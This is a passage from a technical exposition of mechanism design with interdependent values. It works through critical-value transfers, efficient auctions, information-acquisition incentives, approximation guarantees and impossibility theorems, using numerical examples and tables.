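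$$t_i(r, s_{-i}) = h_i(s_{-i}) + \int_{\underline{s}_i}^{r} \Big[\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x}\big(x^*(z, s_{-i}), z, s_{-i}\big)\Big] \, \frac{\partial x^*}{\partial z}(z, s_{-i}) \, dz,$$

where $\underline{s}_i$ is agent $i$'s lowest possible signal. The factor $\partial x^*/\partial z$ is how far the decision moves when the signal rises a little. The sum in brackets is what a small move is worth to the others. It uses the signal $z$ at which the move happens, whatever agent $i$ finally reports. The integral adds up these effects from the lowest signal to the reported one, and $h_i$ is the usual term that agent $i$ cannot influence.

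Unlike the naive Groves transfer, the integral creates no misvaluation term. It keeps only the effect that works through the decision.

To see that honesty is optimal, consider how agent $i$'s payoff changes as it raises its report $r$. Because $x^*$ is efficient at signal $r$, the marginal values of all the agents sum to zero there, so the others' marginal values equal minus agent $i$'s own at that signal. The slope of its payoff is therefore

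$$\Big[\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x}(x^*(r, s_{-i}), s_i, s_{-i}) - \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x}(x^*(r, s_{-i}), r, s_{-i})\Big] \frac{\partial x^*}{\partial r}.$$

Suppose a higher signal makes agent $i$ want a larger $x$ and also makes the efficient $x$ larger. The agent's payoff then rises with its report $r$ until $r$ reaches the true signal and falls after that, so the truth is the best report. The counterpart of single crossing here is that an agent's signal must move the efficient decision in the same direction as it moves the agent's preferred decision.

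In the order-size example, suppose the partners' tastes are known to be $\theta_1 = 3$ and $\theta_2 = 1$. If the posterior mean of demand is $m$, the efficient order is $m + 2$, which exceeds partner 2's ideal by 1. Increasing the order slightly from there lowers partner 2's payoff at a rate of 2 per unit, and the order rises one for one with $m$. Under the formula, partner 1 therefore pays an extra 2 for each unit by which its signal raises the mean. This is the same charge that deterred lies about demand when the designer knew the tastes. In the sale of an object, the decision changes only once, at the critical signal, so the integral reduces to a single payment of 6.

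Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean gave a version for discrete signals in 1985, which is the earliest ex-post incentive-compatible mechanism for interdependent values that McLean and Postlewaite know of. With signals numbered $1, 2, 3, \dots$, it sets

$$t_i(s) = t_i(1, s_{-i}) - \sum_{z=2}^{s_i} \big[v_i(x(z, s_{-i}), z, s_{-i}) - v_i(x(z-1, s_{-i}), z, s_{-i})\big].$$

For each step up in the signal, the agent pays the higher type's value for the resulting change in the decision. The formula uses the agent's own values instead of the others', so it works for any decision rule that rises with the agent's signal, whether or not the rule is efficient.

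Suppose the signals in the running example are whole numbers and ties go to bidder 2. If bidder 2's signal is 4, bidder 1 needs a signal of at least 5 to win, and under Crémer and McLean's transfer it then pays $5 + 2 = 7$. Any price from 6 to 7 would keep bidder 1 truthful at signals of both 4 and 5, and 7 earns the seller the most.

### Auctions in which the seller need not know the value functions

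To compute a critical value, the seller has to know how each bidder's value depends on everyone's signals. Dasgupta and Maskin consider this a serious objection. They look for rules that don't depend on such details, a goal economists call the Wilson doctrine after Robert Wilson.

With two bidders, an ordinary second-price auction is enough. Eric Maskin proved this in 1992, and Perry and Reny (1999), in *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, reproduce the argument. Each bidder finds the rival signal that would make the two values equal and bids what the object would then be worth. In the running example, bidder 1 supposes that its rival's signal is also 10 and bids 15, while bidder 2 bids 6. Bidder 1 wins and pays 6, which is the critical value, computed by the bidders themselves.

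The second-price auction can be efficient even when the bidders are asymmetric. When the values were $s_1 + 0.5s_2$ and $s_2$, misreporting under the pivot transfer led to an equilibrium in which bidder 2 won one time in twelve instead of the efficient one time in four. In the second-price auction, bidder 1 can bid $2s_1$ and bidder 2 can bid $s_2$. Bidder 2 then wins exactly when $s_2 > 2s_1$, which is when it has the higher value.

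The method fails with three bidders, as Maskin's example showed, because a single bid cannot adjust to the third bidder's signal. Dasgupta and Maskin solve this by asking each bidder for a contingent bid, a function that gives how much to bid for every value the object might have to its rivals.

In the running example, bidder 1 doesn't know bidder 2's signal, but if it learned that the object was worth $v_2$ to bidder 2, it could deduce that the signal was $v_2 - 5$. Its honest bid function is therefore $b_1(v_2) = 10 + 0.5(v_2 - 5) = 7.5 + 0.5v_2$. Similarly, bidder 2's is $b_2(v_1) = 3 + 0.5v_1$. The seller looks for the pair of values consistent with both functions and finds the true values, 12 and 9, so bidder 1 wins. The seller can find the critical value from bidder 2's function alone. It is the value to bidder 1 at which bidder 2 would bid the same amount, and solving $v = 3 + 0.5v$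 gives 6.

The seller doesn't need to know the signals or value functions for this, but the bidders need to know a good deal about each other's. Dasgupta and Maskin call that a strong assumption. Perry and Reny add that the scheme is complicated. Each bidder has to submit a continuum of bids, and if several pairs of values are consistent with the functions, the bidders must all name the correct one. But the scheme works for any number of goods, whether they are substitutes or complements.

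Perry and Reny's auction has two rounds. In the first, the bidders report their signals, and the seller publishes the reports. In the second, each bidder submits a separate bid against each rival, as though the two were alone in a second-price auction. A bidder wins if it outbids every rival, and it pays the highest bid its rivals made against it.

Suppose three bidders with signals $x$, $y$ and $z$ have the values

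$$3x + y + 2z, \qquad 2x + 3y + z, \qquad 3z.$$

Let $x = y = 0.5$ and $z = 0.6$, so the bidders' values are 3.2, 3.1 and 1.8. Bidder 1 bids 3.25 against bidder 2, who bids 2.9 against bidder 1. Bidder 1 also beats bidder 3, who bids 1.8, so bidder 1 wins and pays 2.9. This is its value at $x = 0.4$, the lowest signal with which it would have won. If $z$ is 0.4 instead, bidder 2 wins, as it should, and pays 2.75.

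This design gives bidders no strong reason to be honest in the first round, because a bidder's report in that round doesn't affect its own payoff in equilibrium. Perry and Reny suggest replacing the reports with real bids that would count if the auction ended early, though in equilibrium it ends early with probability zero.

Their auction can also sell several identical units, provided that each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In the late 1990s, Lawrence Ausubel designed an ascending auction for this setting, in which the price rises until demand equals supply. According to Perry and Reny, when values are interdependent, Ausubel's auction is sure to be efficient only if the bidders are symmetric, their signals are affiliated (roughly, a high signal makes other high signals more likely) and each wants units at a constant value up to a fixed capacity. Ausubel also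 gave a direct mechanism that needs none of these restrictions, but the seller has to know the value functions.

### Inefficient equilibria

Chung and Ely show how inefficient equilibria arise in the two-bidder second-price auction. When bidder $i$'s value is $s_i + 0.5s_j$ and signals lie between 0 and 1, the efficient bid is $1.5s_i$. An inefficient equilibrium keeps these bids except for signals between 0.4 and 0.6, where bidder 1 bids $0.6 + 0.5s_1$ and bidder 2 bids $0.4 + 0.5s_2$.

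If both signals are in the range, bidder 1 always wins. With signals of 0.45 and 0.55, for example, it wins an object worth 0.725 to it and 0.775 to bidder 2. Neither bidder regrets its bid, because bidder 1 pays only 0.675 and bidder 2 would have had to pay 0.825 to win. Bidder 1's aggressive bidding justifies bidder 2's cautious bidding, and vice versa.

With private values, inefficient equilibria rely on dominated bids, which a sensible bidder would avoid. But when values are interdependent, the bids in Chung and Ely's equilibria aren't dominated if the range of changed signals is small enough.

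However, they are open to a longer chain of reasoning. Consider who might bid 0.9 in this auction:

- A bidder with a signal below 0.4 wouldn't, because the object can't be worth 0.9 to it even if its rival's signal is 1. A bidder with a signal above 0.9 would bid more, because the object is worth more than 0.9 to it even if its rival's signal is 0.
- A bidder who wins at a price of 0.9 can therefore infer that its rival's signal is between 0.4 and 0.9, which adds between 0.2 and 0.45 to the object's value. Only bidders with signals between 0.45 and 0.7 would now bid 0.9.
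- Repeating the argument narrows the range to between 0.55 and 0.675.

The range halves each round and converges to 0.6, the signal at which 0.9 is the efficient bid. Chung and Ely's result for two bidders holds for every order of elimination that eventually removes each dominated strategy.

The range shrinks because the rival's signal counts for only half as much as the bidder's own. If a third bidder joins whose signal also counts for half, the rivals' signals together count for as much as the bidder's own, and the range stops shrinking. A bidder's own signal must therefore outweigh all the others combined, which is the condition from earlier. Chung and Ely prove this only for the generalised VCG mechanism. The revelation principle fails for iterated elimination, so a different auction might still succeed.

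Efficient equilibria can earn the seller different amounts. In an example from Perry and Reny, bidder 1 values an object at $2 + 3x + y$ and bidder 2 values it at $2x + 2y$, where the signals $x$ and $y$ are between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 should always win, and does whether bidder 2 bids $2y$ or $1 + y$. Each bid is part of an ex-post equilibrium, but the second earns the seller more unless $y = 1$.

### Incentives to gather information

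The analysis so far takes bidders' signals as given. If bidders must pay to acquire them, the generalised VCG auction can give them the wrong incentives to do so, even though it uses the signals well once bidders have them.

Suppose in the running example that bidder 2's signal is 4, and bidder 1 must do research to learn its own signal, which is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Without research, bidder 1 acts as though its signal were the average, 3, and loses. If it does the research and learns that its signal is 6, it wins an object worth 8 and pays 6, for a gain of 2. But the object would have been worth 7 to bidder 2, so the group gains only 1. On average, the research is worth 1 to bidder 1 and 0.5 to the group. If it costs 0.7, bidder 1 will pay for it, although the group would be better off if it didn't.

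The winner's price does not depend on its own report, which makes the auction truthful but also makes the winner's gain from a higher signal larger than the group's. When bidder 1 wins and its signal rises, its price stays fixed, so it keeps the whole increase in its own value. Bidder 2's value also rises, and the group forgoes that increase when bidder 1 takes the object. If the price included the increase in bidder 2's value, it would depend on bidder 1's report, and bidder 1 would understate its signal.

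Bergemann and colleagues analyse information acquisition by bidders with values $s_i + \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} s_j$, who can each do research in secret, at a fixed cost, to learn their own signal. If a bidder's research makes it the winner and the highest rival signal is $y$, the bidder gains $s_i - y$ but the group gains only $(1 - \alpha)(s_i - y)$. When $\alpha$ is positive, at least as many bidders do research in equilibrium as would be best for the group. The gap between private and social gains grows with $\alpha$ and shrinks as more bidders become informed. When $\alpha = 1$, as in the wallet game, research has no social value because the object is worth the same to everyone. When $\alpha$ is negative, a higher signal for one bidder lowers its rivals' values, and bidders do too little research.

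Positive interdependence can lead to too little research as well as too much. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, there are two bidders with signals uniform between $-5$ and 1, and the seller can keep the object. If only one bidder does research, the object is worth at most $1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 0$ to that bidder, so research by one bidder alone is useless. Each bidder's research is worth more if the other does it too, and Bergemann and colleagues show that bidders may then do too little in equilibrium. Bidders may also do too little when a signal would mainly help to choose between two rivals, since a bidder who won't win has little reason to acquire it.

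Bergemann and Välimäki show that with private values, the VCG mechanism gives every agent the right incentive to gather information and then makes the efficient decision. With interdependent values, no mechanism can in general do both. A designer may therefore prefer to give up some efficiency at the allocation stage. *Efficient Mechanisms with Information Acquisition* (2016) finds that this isn't worthwhile when interdependence is low or there are many bidders. When interdependence is high or there are few bidders, the best mechanism discourages information gathering by sometimes choosing the winner at random. Bergemann and colleagues also suggest that an entry fee might help.

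### Guarantees without single crossing

When single crossing fails, truthful auctions are usually judged by their approximation ratio. This is the highest value among the bidders divided by the winner's value (averaged over any lottery), at the signals that make the ratio largest. A ratio of 1 means full efficiency, and a ratio of 2 means that the auction always secures at least half of the highest value on average.

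Without any condition on values, a truthful auction that doesn't use lotteries cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible welfare. Suppose bidder 1's signal is 0 or 1. Bidder 1's value is 1 at signal 0 and 2 at signal 1, while bidder 2's value is 0 at signal 0 and 1,000 at signal 1. If bidder 1 wins with signal 0, truthfulness requires that it also win with signal 1, where the auction then secures 2 out of a possible 1,000. If bidder 1 loses with signal 0, the auction secures nothing at that signal. Picking one of $n$ bidders at random guarantees $1/n$ of the best possible welfare in expectation, and Eden and colleagues show that in general no truthful auction can do better.

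They therefore measure how badly single crossing fails. Values are $c$-single-crossing if a bidder's signal raises a rival's value by at most $c$ times as much as it raises the bidder's own. In one of their examples, two retail chains each survey local incomes before bidding for a shop. One sells ordinary goods and values the site at $0.06 + m$, where $m$ is the average of the two estimates, while the other sells luxuries and values it at $m^{1.1}$. If the estimates are between 1 and 2, $c$ is about 1.18. In the example with values $s_1 + 2$ and $2s_1$, $c$ is 2. Always giving the object to agent 1 yields more than half of the best value at every signal, which matches a ratio of $c$.

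The table gives the best known ratios for truthful auctions of a single object. The ratios hold under the assumption that no bidder's value falls when any signal rises. The submodular row comes from the summary by Loiseau and colleagues, and the rows on $c$-single crossing come from Eden and colleagues.

| Condition on values | Auction | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Single crossing | Generalised VCG | 1 |
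| None | Random bidder | $n$ |
| $c$-single crossing, two bidders | No lottery | $c$ |
| $c$-single crossing, two possible signals per bidder | No lottery | $c$ |
| $c$-single crossing, any number of bidders | No lottery | $(n-1)c$ |
| $c$-single crossing, any number of bidders | Lottery | $2\sqrt{n}\,c^{3/2}$ |
| $c$-single crossing and concave | Lottery | $2c$ |
| Submodular over signals | Lottery | 3.315 |

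Concavity means roughly that values respond less to a signal when the signals are already high. Submodularity over signals is a similar diminishing-returns condition, and it needs no bound on $c$. No auction can guarantee a ratio below 2 for all submodular values, and a ratio of 2 is achievable with only two bidders or two possible signals. The best ratio for the general submodular case lies between 2 and 3.315.

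Some of these guarantees are weak. The ratio $2\sqrt{n}\,c^{3/2}$ improves on picking a bidder at random only if $n > 4c^3$, which means more than 32 bidders when $c = 2$. The ratio $(n-1)c$ is often worse than the ratio of $n$ from picking at random, although an auction without a lottery secures its share every time instead of on average.

*Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values* (Feldman, Mauras and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to agents who arrive in random order and must each receive an answer before the next one arrives. If each agent can use only one item, the paper gives a truthful mechanism with a ratio of $4e$, or about 10.9. The result assumes that an agent's value separates into a part for the item and a part for the signals, and that the signals together are never worth more than the sum of what separate groups of them would be worth. Even without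 interdependence, the best known truthful mechanism for this problem has a ratio of $e$, or about 2.7. For agents who want bundles of items, no truthful mechanism with a constant ratio is known, with or without interdependence.

Lotteries help much less in hiring than in selling. In an example from Loiseau and colleagues, Alice can renovate a house for 1 if it is in good condition and 100 if it is not, while Bob would rebuild it for 10 in either case. Again, only Bob knows the condition. If the house is in good condition, a coin flip costs 5.5 on average, when the best possible cost is 1. Raising Bob's cost to 1,000 makes the coin flip cost about 500, so it guarantees no fixed ratio to the best possible cost. Hiring the wrong person can cost any amount, whereas selling to the wrong bidder loses at most the item's value to the right one.

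A designer could compute the best truthful auction for the particular value functions at hand instead of looking for a guarantee that covers a whole class of values. Loiseau and colleagues show that this takes time polynomial in the size of the full table of values if the auction can use lotteries. Without lotteries, the problem is easy for two bidders but NP-hard for four, so no efficient algorithm exists for four bidders unless P = NP.

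It remains NP-hard even to tell whether a truthful auction can be fully efficient or every truthful auction falls short by some large factor. The difficulty must come from how breaking one tie restricts the ways others can be broken. If every signal profile had only one bidder with the highest value, the efficient rule would be unique, and checking whether it is monotone would be easy.

The table of values is itself a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of bidders. Loiseau and colleagues prove that for some instances, finding the outcome for one profile of reports requires looking up on the order of $k^n$ values, where $n$ is the number of bidders and $k$ is the number of possible signals per bidder. With ten bidders and ten possible signals each, that is about ten billion values.

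## When no message-based transfer can work

Critical-value payments make honesty optimal when everyone knows the agents' tastes, so that each agent's private information is a single number. An agent with private tastes $\theta_i$ and a private signal $s_i$ has two numbers to report. With private values, the VCG mechanism works even when many numbers describe an agent's tastes. But if the relative importance of $\theta_i$ and $s_i$ to the agent differs from their relative importance to the group, no transfer computed from reports can get the agent to reveal both.

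### A price that would have to depend on the buyer's own signal

Suppose two advertisers compete for one slot. Advertiser $i$ earns $\theta_i$ per click, and users would click on either advertisement at the same unknown rate $\omega$. The slot is worth $\theta_i E[\omega \mid s_1, s_2]$ to advertiser $i$, so the efficient rule gives it to the advertiser with the higher value per click, whatever the signals are. No message-based transfer makes honesty an ex-post equilibrium under this rule. The proof is short:

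1. Fix advertiser 2's report. If two winning reports by advertiser 1 led to different transfers, it would always submit the one with the better transfer. All its winning reports must therefore lead to the same transfer, and so must all its losing reports. The difference between the two is a price $p(\theta_2, s_2)$ that advertiser 1 cannot influence.
2. Advertiser 1 wants the slot at this price if $\theta_1 E[\omega \mid s_1, s_2] > p$, and the efficient rule gives it the slot if $\theta_1 > \theta_2$. The two conditions agree for every $\theta_1$ only if $p = \theta_2 E[\omega \mid s_1, s_2]$.
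3. This has to hold for every $s_1$, but $p$ doesn't depend on $s_1$. It is therefore impossible if advertiser 1's signal can change the expected click rate.

For example, let $\theta_2 = 1$, and suppose the expected click rate is 0.1 if advertiser 1 has a bad signal and 0.3 if it has a good one. The price would have to be 0.1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. A seller who charges 0.2 makes mistakes in both directions:

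- If advertiser 1 earns 1.5 per click and has a bad signal, the slot is worth 0.15 to it, so it refuses to buy. It should have won, because the slot is worth only 0.1 to advertiser 2.
- If advertiser 1 earns 0.8 per click and has a good signal, the slot is worth 0.24 to it, so it buys. It should have lost, because the slot is worth 0.3 to advertiser 2.

No other price works either, because selling to the first of these types requires a price of at most 0.15 and keeping out the second requires a price of at least 0.24.

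The seller could solve the problem if it knew either the signals or the tastes. If it knew the signals, it could charge advertiser 1 the slot's value to advertiser 2, as in an ordinary second-price auction. Knowing the tastes instead would let it give the slot, free of charge, to the advertiser with the higher value per click. Charging per click would also work here, but that transfer depends on users' clicks as well as on reports.

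The first step is a general fact about ex-post equilibrium. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, credits it to Chung and Ely and calls the resulting prices "personalized". The argument makes no assumption about the signal distribution and doesn't require smooth values. Bergemann and colleagues reach the same conclusion about payments per impression (charges each time an advertisement appears).

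### Why one number cannot stand in for two

In principle, a designer could code the two numbers as one, for example by interleaving their digits, but the results for one-dimensional signals would not apply. Bikhchandani points out that although such a code loses no information, values would no longer be continuous in the coded number or rise steadily with it, and those results need both properties.

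A more natural summary, the object's worth to the agent itself, leaves out what the others need to know. In an example from Dasgupta and Maskin, two drillers bid for a tract with an eastern and a western region. Driller 1 privately knows its cost $c_1$ and the quantity of oil $q_1$ in the east, and driller 2 privately knows its cost $c_2$ and the quantity $q_2$ in the west. Oil sells for 1 per unit, so the tract is worth $q_1 + q_2 - c_i$ to driller $i$, and the driller with the lower cost should win.

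Suppose driller 2's cost is 0.4 and driller 1 can be one of two types. One type has found 1.4 units and has a cost of 0.2, and the other has found 1.8 units and has a cost of 0.6. Both value the tract at $1.2 + q_2$, so they have no reason to behave differently. But the type with the cost of 0.2 should win, and the type with the cost of 0.6 should lose.

Dasgupta and Maskin turn this into a general result, a version of which Maskin had proved in 1992. Suppose a bidder has two types that value the object equally whatever the others' signals are, but the efficient winner differs between the two types at some profile of the others' signals. If the bidder's signals are independent of the others', no auction is efficient in Bayesian equilibrium. They consider only equilibria in which a bidder behaves the same way whenever it faces the same decision problem. Independence matters because it gives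 the two types the same beliefs about their rivals. If their beliefs differed, the designer might be able to use that to tell the types apart.

The designer can still aim for the best outcome that incentives allow. Dasgupta and Maskin do this by treating the net figure $t_i = q_i - c_i$ as driller $i$'s only signal and averaging over everything else. Suppose the quantities are uniform between 1 and 2 and the costs uniform between 0 and 1. A driller with net figure $t$ has then found $1 + t/2$ units on average, so the tract is worth

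$$t_1 + 1 + \tfrac12 t_2$$

to driller 1 on average, given both net figures. This is the form $s_i + 0.5\,s_j$ again, plus a constant. A critical-value payment therefore works, and the driller with the higher net figure wins.

The winner's cost is then about 0.38 on average. It would be 0.33 if the cheaper driller always won and 0.5 if the seller picked the winner at random, so the auction achieves 70 per cent of the possible saving.

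### A decision that both agents care about

The auction examples have only a few possible outcomes. Bergemann and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a decision that varies by degree, the order $x$ that two partners choose when demand $\omega$ is unknown and partner $i$ would like to order $\theta_i$ more than demand. Write $m(s)$ for the posterior mean of demand. The efficient order is

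$$x^* = \tfrac12(\theta_1 + \theta_2) + m(s).$$

The example is favourable to the designer. Each taste and each signal is a single number, and a higher signal from either partner makes both want a larger order, as the counterpart of single crossing requires. If the tastes were known, the integral formula for decisions that vary by degree would therefore make honest reporting optimal.

The main assumption is that partner 1's signal is informative. There must be some signal $s_2$ of partner 2 and two signals $s_1$ and $s_1'$ of partner 1 such that

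$$m(s_1, s_2) \ne m(s_1', s_2).$$

Bergemann and colleagues also assume that tastes fill an interval and that $m$ is differentiable and increasing in each signal. Both assumptions hold, for instance, if each signal is demand plus independent normal noise, with the tails cut off to keep everything bounded.

Suppose that some transfer $t_1(\theta, s)$ makes honesty an ex-post equilibrium. It must deter every lie, including lies about taste alone and lies about the signal alone. Each of these two requirements determines its form.

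**Lies about taste.** If partner 1 reports its signal honestly, the problem has private values, and the transfer must be a Groves transfer:

$$t_1 = H(\theta_2, s) - \tfrac14(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2.$$

Here $H$ can be any function of partner 2's taste and both signals. It includes the posterior variance, which Bergemann and colleagues write separately. Green and Laffont, and also Holmström, showed in the 1970s that no other form is possible. A slightly higher reported taste moves the order closer to partner 1's ideal, and the transfer must exactly cancel this gain, which fixes the transfer's slope in $\theta_1$.

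**Lies about the signal.** If partner 1 reports its taste honestly, the transfer must instead charge it for moving the posterior mean:

$$t_1 = k(\theta, s_2) - (\theta_1 - \theta_2)\,m(s).$$

Here $k$ can be any function of the two tastes and partner 2's signal. Again, the transfer has to cancel the gain from a small lie, which fixes its slope in $s_1$.

To see that the two forms conflict, replace $s_1$ with $s_1'$ and leave everything else unchanged. Under the first form, the transfer changes by the change in $H$. Under the second, it changes by $-(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ times the change in the mean. Since both describe the same transfer,

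$$H(\theta_2, s_1', s_2) - H(\theta_2, s_1, s_2) = -(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\big[m(s_1', s_2) - m(s_1, s_2)\big].$$

The right side depends on $\theta_1$ because the two means differ, but the left side does not. The equation therefore cannot hold for every $\theta_1$, so no such transfer exists.

Suppose, for example, that $\theta_2 = 1$ and that the signal $s_1'$ raises the mean from 10 to 11. To deter lies about the signal, the transfer must fall by 2 if partner 1's taste is 3 and by 4 if it is 5. But to deter lies about taste, the transfer must fall by the same amount in both cases.

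A compromise charge of 2 per unit of the mean deters lies about the signal only from a partner with a taste of 3. A partner with a taste of 5 can overstate the mean by 1, which reduces its loss from 4 to 1 and raises its charge by 2, for a net gain of 1. A partner with a taste of 1 gains the same amount by understating the mean by 1. Making the charge depend on the reported taste doesn't help either, because partner 1 can then lower its charge by misreporting its taste, as in the earlier example.

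The proof also covers the case where demand is exactly $s_1 + s_2$ and honest reports would reveal it completely, so the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty that remains once the signals are pooled. Knowing this formula doesn't help the designer, because a partner that misreports its signal also changes the demand that the designer calculates. The two forms would be compatible, however, if partner 1's signal were redundant given partner 2's.

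### Bayesian equilibrium with independent signals

The theorem of Bergemann and colleagues concerns ex-post equilibrium. Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2001 *Econometrica* article on efficient design shows that efficiency is also unattainable under the weaker notion of Bayesian equilibrium when signals are independent across agents. In their model, an agent's value for each alternative is a weighted sum of the agents' signals about it.

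A simplified version of one of their examples shows the conflict. Suppose a group chooses between alternatives A and B, and only agent 1 has information, consisting of two numbers $s_A$ and $s_B$. A is worth $s_A$ to agent 1 and also to agent 2. B is worth $s_B$ to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. The group should choose A if $2s_A > s_B$.

Since nobody else has anything to report, the designer can only attach a fixed transfer to each alternative. Agent 1 then chooses A if $s_A$ plus the transfer for A exceeds $s_B$ plus the transfer for B. If $s_A = 1$ and $s_B = 2$, the two alternatives are equally good for the group. Agent 1 must also be indifferent at this type, or it would choose wrongly at some nearby type, so the transfer for A must be 1 higher than the transfer for B. But the alternatives are also equally good for the group if $s_A = 2$ and $s_B = 4$, and there the difference in transfers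 would have to be 2.

The types at which agent 1 is indifferent lie on a line with a slope of 1, and those at which the group is indifferent lie on a line with a slope of 2. Efficiency requires the lines to coincide. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this a congruence condition. For every pair of alternatives $k$ and $k'$ that an agent's signal can affect, it requires

$$\frac{a_k}{a_{k'}} = \frac{A_k}{A_{k'}},$$

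where $a_k$ is the weight of the agent's signal about $k$ in its own value, and $A_k$ is the sum of that signal's weights in everyone's values. In the example, the ratios are 1 and 2.

The condition holds if values are private or if each signal has the same weight for everyone. Otherwise the set of weights that satisfy it has measure zero, and economists say that efficiency is "generically" impossible in that case. When each agent's information is a single number, the alternatives only need to have the same order in both respects, which is true for many sets of weights.

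Jehiel and Moldovanu also prove that efficiency is impossible if an agent has information that affects others but not itself. This result covers Maskin's 1992 case, where a bidder's signal has a private part and a common part. After a change of variables, one component of the signal is the object's value to the bidder, and the other affects only the rival's value. Efficiency fails even if the effect on the rival is tiny, although the loss may then be small.

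The impossibility result for Bayesian equilibrium relies on independent signals, but Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) explain in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* that the result for ex-post equilibrium holds for any distribution of signals. An ex-post equilibrium doesn't depend on beliefs, so one that existed with correlated signals would still be an equilibrium with the same value functions and independent signals. It would then also be a Bayesian equilibrium, which the 2001 theorem rules out.

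Every posterior equilibrium is also a Bayesian equilibrium, so the same reasoning applies to coarser messages. If signals are independent and the congruence condition fails, concealing the agents' types from one another cannot restore efficiency.

### Rules that need not be efficient

*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that, with multidimensional signals and interdependent values, the only deterministic rules that can generically be implemented in ex-post equilibrium are constant ones, even if the designer gives up on efficiency. A constant rule chooses the same decision whatever the agents report. The theorem requires at least two agents with multidimensional signals, whereas the impossibility of efficiency requires only one.

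The earlier auction in which bidder $i$ values the object at $p_i + c_i c_j$ shows how the proof works. Suppose that one of the two bidders must get the object. Each faces a price that depends only on the other's report, $\pi_1(p_2, c_2)$ for bidder 1 and $\pi_2(p_1, c_1)$ for bidder 2. On the border between the profiles where bidder 1 wins and those where bidder 2 wins, both must be indifferent:

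$$p_1 + c_1 c_2 = \pi_1(p_2, c_2), \qquad p_2 + c_1 c_2 = \pi_2(p_1, c_1).$$

If $c_2$ rises slightly along the border while bidder 1's signals stay fixed, the second equation requires $p_2$ to fall by $c_1$ for each unit that $c_2$ rises. The first equation then requires $\pi_1$ to rise at the same rate. For each pair $(p_2, c_2)$, the border contains many values of $c_1$, and $\pi_1$ can meet this requirement for all of them only if it does not depend on $c_2$ and falls one for one as $p_2$ rises. So $\pi_1 = K - p_2$ for some constant $K$, and by the same argument $\pi_2 = K - p_1$.

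With these prices, each bidder wants the object exactly when $p_1 + p_2 + c_1 c_2 > K$. Either both want it or neither does, so the prices cannot divide the profiles between them. This derivation assumes that prices vary smoothly, but Jehiel and colleagues show that prices with jumps also fail.

The table sets out what each theorem assumes.

| Theorem | Equilibrium | Signals | Who has two-part information | What is impossible |
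|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Maskin, after Maskin (1992) | Bayesian | Independent | One bidder, with equal-value types that call for different winners | An efficient auction |
| Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) | Bayesian | Independent | At least one agent | An efficient rule, for almost all weights |
| Jehiel and colleagues (2006) | Ex-post | Any | At least two agents | Any deterministic rule that isn't constant, generically |
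| Bergemann and colleagues (2024) | Ex-post | Any, if partner 1's is informative | Both partners | The efficient order |

Later work extends the third of these results beyond payoffs that are linear in money. Hashimoto (2008), in *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions*, finds that with two agents and two alternatives, a rule must still be almost constant. If the designer can't use money, Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, prove that deterministic ex-post implementation is impossible unless values are almost private or almost common.

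### When the seller can keep the object

Bikhchandani objects that the 2006 theorem doesn't cover ordinary auctions. The theorem assumes that for any two outcomes, at least two agents care which one occurs. This is false if bidders care only about what they get themselves, since only bidder 1 then cares whether bidder 1 gets the object or nobody does. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out non-trivial ex-post mechanisms in these auctions, and Bikhchandani constructs one.

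In the example with values $p_i + c_i c_j$, the seller offers the object to bidder $i$ at a price of $p_j + c_j$. Honesty is optimal because the price depends only on the other bidder's report. The two bidders also never both want to buy. If bidder $i$ does, then

$$p_i + c_i c_j > p_j + c_j \ge p_j + c_i c_j,$$

so $p_i > p_j$, and this cannot be true of both bidders. The inequality also shows that whenever the object sells, it goes to the bidder who values it more.

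The price extends the critical value to two-part signals. With one-part signals, the winner pays its value at the single signal where the two bidders tie. With two-part signals, many types of bidder $i$ share the same value, but the rival's value differs among these types. To be sure that the winner has the higher value, the seller has to charge the rival's highest possible value across all of them.

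This construction doesn't restore efficiency, which here requires the bidder with the higher $p$ to win. Suppose the rival has $p = 0.3$ and $c = 0.8$. A bidder with $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0$ should win and one with $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$ should lose, but both value the object at 0.5. They also face the same price, so the seller cannot separate them, as in the advertising slot example.

The seller avoids selling to the wrong bidder by often not selling at all. Against the same rival, a bidder with $p = 0.8$ and $c = 0.25$ values the object at 1.0 but would have to pay 1.1. The rival values it at 0.5 and would have to pay 1.05, so the seller keeps the object. One value is twice the other here, although Bikhchandani describes this loss as a result of enforcing incentives when the bidders' values are close.

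Charging bidder $i$ the lower price $p_j + c_j^2$ leads to more sales. Bikhchandani proves that no other ex-post mechanism does at least as well at every profile and better at some. However, the object now sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. If the first bidder has $(p, c) = (0.5, 0.2)$ and the second has $(0.4, 0.8)$, the second wins although it values the object at 0.56 and the first values it at 0.66.

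If all four numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the averages are as follows.

| Rule | Chance that the object sells | Average value to whoever gets it (0 if unsold) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule (no prices work) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Price $p_j + c_j$ | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Price $p_j + c_j^2$ | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Always give it to bidder 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

On average, Bikhchandani's first mechanism does worse than ignoring the reports and giving the object to bidder 1. The second does better than that but falls about 11 per cent short of efficiency.

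Bikhchandani extends the existence result to any number of bidders, and to several objects if a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. The proof requires a bidder's signals to raise its own value at least as much as they raise a rival's. It also requires bidders not to care who else gets an object, so it doesn't cover the two partners, who both care about every change in the order.

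## Small informational influence and correlated signals

The partner in the last section could profit by lying because its signal moved the posterior mean. The impossibility theorem applies however small that movement is, but an agent whose report barely changes the designer's beliefs about the state can't gain much by lying. McLean and Postlewaite prove a general result of this kind, then remove the remaining incentive to lie with small payments, which work only if the agents' signals are correlated.

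### A bound on the gain from lying

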